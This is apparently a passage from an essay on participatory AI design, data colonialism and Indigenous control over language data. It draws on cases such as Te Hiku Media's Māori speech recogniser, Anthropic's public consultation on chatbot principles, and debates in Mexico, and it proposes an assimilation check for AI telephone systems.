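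Udoewa says that when team members disagree, the community should first decide how it will make decisions. This works when everyone accepts the rule and who gets to vote on it. It would not have helped Jeannette Corbiere Lavell, whose dispute with the National Indian Brotherhood was over who belonged. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines the brokers who manage the relationship between data scientists and participants in some projects. But a broker on the company's payroll may find it hard to report that people want the project to end.

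A group often does not have to agree. In PIUMA, a project to help autistic adults find their way around, participants in the same workshop room had conflicting sensory needs. An app can let each person choose how much to display, so the group does not have to settle on one setting. Agreement matters more for decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a clinic should screen children for autism by camera. In those cases, the team should at least publish the minority's objections and give extra weight to the views of the people who would live with the result.

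### Can a billion people co-design a model?

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) argues that communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose, because participation depends on a particular setting. It proposes that people instead shape what others build on the model, including shared rules and tools for a field such as medicine and specific uses within that field. A school could decide with its pupils and teachers how a chatbot gives feedback on essays, but none of them could change what the model had already learned.

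Companies can still ask the public about a model's general rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *The urban right to AI* lists this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, among participatory projects. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to its released models.

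The consultation changed a product that many people use, but it also shows the limits of consultation. Opinion polls work at this scale because a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a majority's view to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or a billion. However, autistic people are an estimated 1–2% of the population, so such a sample would include only 10 to 20 of them, too few to show how they differ among themselves. Anthropic also chose the question and could have ignored the answers.

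Participants have more influence in smaller systems. For WeBuildAI (2019), researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity that had to decide which organisation should get each donation of surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a model of each person's judgement. For every donation, the models ranked the recipients and a voting rule combined the rankings. The researchers reported that food was distributed more fairly and that participants thought the process was fairer. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that repeated feedback can shape what a system does, but notes that most participatory efforts remain limited.

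WeBuildAI, AccessASD and NeuroBridge all changed because people took part, but the evidence comes mostly from teams describing their own work. Udoewa observes that formal evaluations of participation are uncommon and often lack detail. A blind comparison between teams led by affected people and teams that only consulted them would be stronger evidence. *Participatory AI* also cites the argument that expanding participation would need investment comparable to what allowed commercial AI to grow.

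### Refusal and its price

The Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson writes about refusal in *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014). In 2010 the Iroquois lacrosse team missed the world championship in England because Britain would not accept the players' Haudenosaunee passports. The players refused to travel on American or Canadian ones because that would have conceded that they belonged to another nation.

Refusing to take part is better when a project's purpose is harmful, because better design would only make the harm more efficient. Refusal also makes sense when taking part would lend a project credibility without changing it, or when people cannot withdraw later, as with voice recordings that a company has already used for training. Counterventions allow for this by giving participants priority in deciding what to study. But the people affected do not always have the power to refuse. In 2015, a New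 Zealand government minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study in which researchers would have scored newborn babies for risk and then watched whether the predictions came true. The families would have had no power to stop it themselves.

Those who refuse may also lose something they need. The Navajo Nation halted genetic research on its land in 2002, partly because it was concerned about how outsiders would use the samples. The ban protected its people from misuse, but they also contributed less to research on treatments that depend on genes, and Navajo leaders have since discussed whether to lift it. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) includes refusal among the values that guide its research on missing and murdered Indigenous people in North America. These cases also show the harm of being left out of data. The Urban Indian Health Institute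 reported 5,712 cases in the United States, but only 116 of them appeared in federal databases. Families there want authorities to record more, provided that the record helps to find people and the communities have a say in its use.

Designers can make a technology easier to refuse by keeping another way to get the same service, such as a person who answers the telephone when a caller does not want to talk to a machine. Refusal is also easier for a group that can build what it needs. Te Hiku Media, which has its own Māori speech recogniser, can turn down a company's offer without giving up speech recognition.

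## Control over language data and the rights of peoples

Few communities are as well placed as Te Hiku Media to build their own language tools. Speech recognisers and chatbots for small languages, where they exist, are usually built by outside companies. The company gathers recordings and text, often from the web and without asking, trains a system on them, and offers the product to the people whose words it used. *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (Hao, 2022) describes how Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who lead Te Hiku, set out to stop large corporations from harvesting the Māori language and selling it back to Māori. Mahelona calls data "the last frontier of colonization".

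Speakers can lose income and control this way, as well as their authority over what counts as correct. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Pam (2026), reports that 4.3% of New Zealanders speak te reo Māori (the Māori language) fluently and about 30% can say more than a few words or phrases. So for every fluent speaker, about six people know some of the language but may not notice a machine's mistakes. ChatGPT answers them fluently in the standardised form taught in schools and used on national television. Many southern speakers say "k" where others say "ng", and a learner from a southern family could conclude from a chatbot that their grandparents spoke badly. If learners then post the chatbot's sentences online, later models may be trained on them.

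OpenAI did not invent the standard form, which Māori teachers and broadcasters helped to spread while trying to save the language. A learner with no fluent relative may also be glad to practise with any patient partner. But speakers could argue with those teachers and broadcasters, who were at least partly accountable to them.

### Data colonialism

The best-known theory of why this is colonial comes from the communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they call the process data colonialism, and they mean "colonialism" literally. They argue that historic colonialism took resources, made the taking seem normal and so supplied the means for industrial capitalism, and that companies now do the same with records of daily life.

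Couldry and Mejias describe a process in which people move their conversations, shopping and work onto platforms that record them. Companies treat the records as an ownerless resource that is "just there", combine them, and profit from predictions made from them. They then justify the collection by claiming that Big Data gives superior knowledge of the world. Couldry and Mejias reject the slogan that data is the new oil, because no data exists until somebody organises life to collect it.

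Couldry and Mejias think data extraction is a new stage of colonialism, which can happen anywhere and has two centres, China and the West. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) distinguishes this from Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism", which concerns American companies' power over software, hardware and networks in countries such as South Africa. Their essay *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026) reduces colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the world for an elite, and a mindset that justifies it. They think the AI industry fits both, because it treats almost everything writers, artists and musicians make as training material.

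*Colonialismo de datos* (2026), an extract from a book, tells the story of how advisers to King Lobengula of the Ndebele distrusted the telegraph wires that Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company was laying across their land, despite being given an innocent explanation. They suspected that the white men meant to tie up their king. The company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893, partly on the pretext that local people were stealing the wire, and later used the telegraph to coordinate troops. By 1930 European immigrants, 5% of the population, held about half of the land in what is now Zimbabwe.

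### Is taking data like taking land?

María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object that data companies' methods are not colonial, because they lack colonialism's physical violence. They prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial rulers also used law and scientific record-keeping, and increasingly relied on them as colonies developed. They see colonialism as essentially a few people's claim to the world's resources, which can be pursued by different methods.

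This reply is only partly convincing. Canadian officials did use registers and schools, but they could call on the police if parents refused. If the definition leaves out both violence and government, it also describes some ordinary monopolies.

The historian Quinn Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, raises different problems. Colonised people usually knew that they were colonised, whereas users often need someone to tell them about data collection. The contrast between "us" and "them" leaves out that empires ruled through local middlemen and traded as well as plundered. Users enjoy their phones, and more than half of Americans have money in the stock market, where technology companies make up a large share. Slobodian concludes that "empire" works better as a rallying cry than as analysis, and would rather talk about capitalism, class and national sovereignty. In the December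 2026 essay, Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still orders the world economy. They say they are tracing how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage, and that the present "is not a cheap copy of the past".

A farmer whose field is taken has nowhere to plant, but a speaker whose recording is copied still has the language. The speaker loses a share of the money, control over how others use the recording, and perhaps some authority over the language. A government can return a field, but a company cannot easily remove one community's speech from a trained model, so permission matters most before training starts.

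The general theory does not fit the strict sense of colonialism, in which one people rules another, because it is hard to say which people rules a teenager in Ohio whose phone records her location. The narrower claim about Māori is much stronger. From 1867 the New Zealand government funded village schools for Māori children on condition that they taught in English, and many teachers punished children for speaking Māori. This is one reason fluent speakers are scarce and recordings of them are valuable. A company that sells the language back to Māori is profiting from a scarcity that colonial rule helped to create, even though the company did not suppress the language itself.

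### Minerals, labour and knowledge

Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, start instead from Quijano's "colonial matrix of power", which covers control of the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They concentrate on the economy and knowledge, and follow AI through its supply chain.

AI's supply chain begins with minerals. About 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, comes from Africa, and mining communities bear the pollution while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Workers then prepare the data. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax to label descriptions of abuse and murder, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The data also represents some countries far more than others. In ImageNet, a collection of pictures that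 shaped modern image recognition, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

The evidence for inequality is strong at every stage, but the evidence that colonial rule caused it varies. Congo's mines have a well-documented colonial history. China's rare-earth mines, which Muldoon and Wu also discuss, mainly serve Chinese industrial policy. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and argues that the industry depends on existing inequalities within and between countries. Venezuelans probably accept such work more because of their country's recent economic collapse than because of Spanish rule. Muldoon and Wu themselves warn against treating everything Western as bad, and say that China's rise complicates the picture.

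Their account is relevant to assimilation mainly where it deals with knowledge. They cite Densua Mumford's criticism that the theory of data colonialism focuses on extraction and doesn't sufficiently address Europe's claim that its own way of knowing is universal. For example, a company could pay every speaker fairly for recordings and still build a chatbot that treats one dialect as the correct one.

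### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio broadcaster and belongs to five iwi, or tribes, of New Zealand's Far North. Its archive holds about thirty years of Māori speech, much of it from elders. To make the archive searchable, staff needed software that could transcribe it, and to train the software they needed recordings with matching text.

Te Hiku started with the elders, whose support and voices it considered essential, but this produced too little speech. It then ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. They gave these recordings to an organisation they knew, for a purpose they shared, on terms that limited how it could use them.

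Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the recogniser transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy. If that is the share of words it gets right, its error rate is about 8%, which is good by Microsoft's guidance. Jones told the NZ Herald that the result came from a meticulous data set, and he also credits high standards of language. Te Hiku has also built a synthetic voice and Rongo, an app that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation. Jones told ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, that Rongo aims to restore the native sound of the language and keep English out of it as far as possible. Rongo also corrects people towards a norm, but the norm comes from Māori speakers, and a learner can delete the app.

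The licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from, without claiming to own them, and may use them only for the benefit of Māori. Outside partners must accept the same terms. Te Hiku's conditions for working with recordings from RNZ, the public broadcaster, forbid reuse beyond what the parties agreed and require a check on how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

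A licence binds only the people who accept it. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on over 1,300 hours of Māori audio, more than four times what the campaign collected. In a 2023 essay, Mahelona and colleagues called Whisper another case study in colonisation, and asked where OpenAI got the recordings and who gave it the right to build on them. NZ Herald (2024) reported Jones's further complaint that global companies set a lower standard for pronunciation and, worse, that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in making their tools.

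Te Hiku's independence has limits. It uses NVIDIA's software, and a government grant of NZ$13 million pays for Papa Reo, its project to build a language platform that smaller Indigenous communities can also use while controlling their own data. The seven-year grant began in 2020 and is close to its end. The licence also makes the recordings harder for Māori start-ups to get than an open dataset, which they could simply download. Somebody has to decide what benefits Māori, and people from other regions may disagree with an organisation owned by five northern iwi.

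Te Hiku's early advantage was that the large companies' products handled te reo badly, but by 2026 ChatGPT wrote it fluently. The case for a Māori system therefore depends less on general accuracy and more on dialects, on who benefits and on who can correct it. In *Peter-Lucas Jones* (Something for the People, 2025), Jones still argues that technology can strengthen Indigenous knowledge if its people control it. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports a similar argument made by the Māori technologist Amber Craig in November 2026. Craig compares today's data systems with the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands where other peoples already lived. She wants Māori to keep control of their data, as a living treasure that people look after and nobody owns.

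### Left out or taken in

When AI systems cannot handle a language, people have fewer occasions to use it. If a clinic's telephone line understands only Spanish, its Zapotec-speaking patients have to speak Spanish, and each service like this gives parents one more reason to raise their children in Spanish. But if a company adds Zapotec, it decides which variety to support, what the system may say, and how much to charge.

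AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) collects statements from several people in Mexico who argued over this dilemma that year. Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec researcher, spoke to an AI assistant in his language, and it apologised for not understanding him. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, warns against believing that a language revives once a machine has learned it. He says children have to learn it from adults, and he sees no point in putting a language into a system "if the code does not belong to us".

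The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil observes that governments encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for hospitals, courts or public offices, which gives the appearance of diversity while the important uses remain in Spanish. In a fairer economy, she wrote in October, nobody would dispute the inclusion of Indigenous languages in AI. Under the present one, she asks whether "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". She also worries that rejecting the technology may lead to a paralysing purism, and does not resolve that problem.

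She is right that communities should answer the question themselves, and some have begun to. In May 2026 Rising Voices, a programme that supports digital activists, brought together fifteen speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in Chiapas to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. Fifteen people cannot decide for everyone who speaks these languages, but they met before anyone had built a product, when it was still easy to refuse.

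The choice is also less stark if a community can build its own tools, which is becoming easier. Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026) reports on a September lecture in which Manuel Mager Hois, a Mexican language-technology researcher, described some of the methods. Developers can adapt a model that has already learned from larger languages, split long words into their meaningful parts, and supply grammar rules that the model would otherwise have to infer from more text than exists. These methods reduce the data a small language needs, but the community still depends on whoever made the starting model unless it can download that model and run it on its own machines.

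### Rights, consent and standards

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their languages and their lands. Its main support in international law is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 8 gives Indigenous peoples the right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. It also asks states to prevent and redress any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving them of their cultural values. The word "effect" is useful because hardly any product team aims at assimilation. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control and develop their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literature, and their intellectual property over it.

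The declaration repeatedly requires free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody uses threats or withholds a needed service to get it. It is prior if people can say no before the work starts, and informed if they know what the developer will do with the data, including later uses. It also has to come from the people as a group, through institutions they choose. This collective requirement is the main difference from ordinary data protection. Under the EU's data protection law, a speaker can agree to a company's use of her own voice, but her consent also gives away some of the language she shares with others. Couldry and Mejias add that companies combine so many sources that individual consent can hardly cover what they infer.

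The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, turn these ideas into guidance under four headings: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are a response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for scientists on making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive could fully follow FAIR by putting a tribe's recordings online for anyone to train AI on, but to follow CARE it would first have to ask who has authority over them.

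For disabled people, the relevant treaty is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Its general principles include respect for difference and acceptance of disabled people as part of human diversity, and it also protects sign languages and Deaf culture. A government that paid for software to train autistic pupils to make eye contact would have trouble reconciling that purpose with respect for difference, though the convention does not forbid skills training that a person wants.

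| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can do about language and AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN declaration on Indigenous peoples | Nobody directly, though some countries, such as Canada, have passed laws to implement it | Gives communities a standard to cite against a government's project |
| Free, prior and informed consent | Governments and companies where national law or a contract requires it | Lets a community refuse before anyone collects data |
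| CARE principles | Nobody, unless a funder, archive or contract adopts them | Tells researchers and archives whom to ask |
| UN disability convention | The states that have ratified it, which do not include the United States | Supports complaints about state programmes that try to make disabled people conform |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU | Gives each person rights over their own recordings, but gives none to a language community |
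| Te Hiku's licence | Whoever accepts it | Limits reuse by partners, but not by a company that copies from the web |
| UNESCO's data commons work | Nobody | Offers advice, training and contacts |

UNESCO has been working on data commons, which let a community set the terms on which others may use its data. In September 2026 it held a meeting in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, and published the conclusions in October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design. A six-month programme will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led projects. This help is sensible but very small in scale, and Microsoft, one of the conveners, stands to gain from the data.

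The binding instruments mostly apply to states, and the standards that deal most directly with language data are not binding. A community with a good archive and a lawyer can partly make up for this with a contract, as Te Hiku has. Governments could do more by requiring companies that sell language tools to public bodies to show where their data came from and who agreed to its use.

### How a tool can pass a discrimination test

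Discrimination law binds companies, but regulators and auditors usually apply it to AI by comparing outcomes between groups. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest rate for any group.

Suppose an employer uses software to score recorded interviews, and 100 speakers of standard English and 100 speakers of a dialect apply. If everyone talks as they do at home, 40 standard speakers and 20 dialect speakers pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.5, and the software fails a fairness test based on that ratio. Now suppose the dialect speakers learn what the software rewards and suppress their dialect, and 40 of them pass too. The ratio is now 1 and the software looks fair, although it has not changed. Its result on the test improves as dialect speakers conform.

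The comparison can also miss pressure that affects everyone. An auditor who compared how much time AI suggestions saved the Indian and American writers would find neither group disadvantaged, even though the two groups' emails had become hard to tell apart.

The law covers more than an audit of pass rates does. Employers often have to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people, which means changing the workplace. Under European law on indirect discrimination, a court considers whether a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a "particular disadvantage", and it could decide that having to hide one's accent every day is one. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applies even if a tool performs equally well for every group. But these rules are exceptions, and an audit of pass rates does not measure the effort people made to pass.

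### An assimilation check

Some laws already require organisations to assess a system's effects before they use it. EU data protection law does so for high-risk processing of personal data, for example. An assimilation check could be one part of such an assessment. For a benefits office that wants to replace its clerks with an automated telephone line, it would turn the four conditions for pressure to assimilate into questions and add a fifth:

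1. **The norm.** Whose recordings did the developer train on, and whose speech did it treat as correct when it counted errors?
2. **What callers change.** Assessors could record the same volunteers talking to a clerk and to the machine, then count repeated attempts, extra minutes and dialect features that disappear.
3. **Who decided.** Did speakers of the affected dialects or languages have any power over the purchase, and what changed because of them?
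4. **The way out.** Can a caller reach a person, and how much longer does it take?
5. **Authority over the language.** If the system also writes or teaches a minority language, do fluent speakers accept its version, and can they correct it?

The second item would reveal burdens that the pass rate does not measure. If callers from two groups complete their claims equally often, but one group needs three attempts and drops its dialect, the office has found a burden it can reduce, perhaps by retraining the recogniser or just keeping more clerks.

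To run the check, assessors would have to record how people speak at home and ask about their ethnicity, which some people would reasonably refuse. A company that assesses itself will tend to find little pressure, so a regulator or a group of affected speakers should see the raw results. A finding of pressure should not automatically ban a system, since a shared norm is sometimes worth its drawbacks, as English is in aviation.

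It would matter most for people whom no other instrument protects. The UN declaration covers Indigenous peoples, not speakers of African American English or a Bavarian dialect. Britain's Equality Act prohibits discrimination over ethnic or national origins, but it does not cover a regional accent alone. American courts sometimes treat an accent as part of a person's national origin, which does not help someone whose family has spoken a local dialect for two centuries. Kyrgyz speakers are a majority in their own country, so the treaty protections for minorities fit them poorly, even though YouTube's recommendations favour Russian. None of these groups has a council that could sign a licence like Te Hiku's.

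The law has occasionally helped dialect speakers anyway. In 1979 a federal judge in Michigan heard the case of Black children whose school in Ann Arbor had ignored their dialect when teaching them to read. He ordered the school district to help its teachers recognise the dialect and use that knowledge in their lessons. The aim was still for the children to read standard English.
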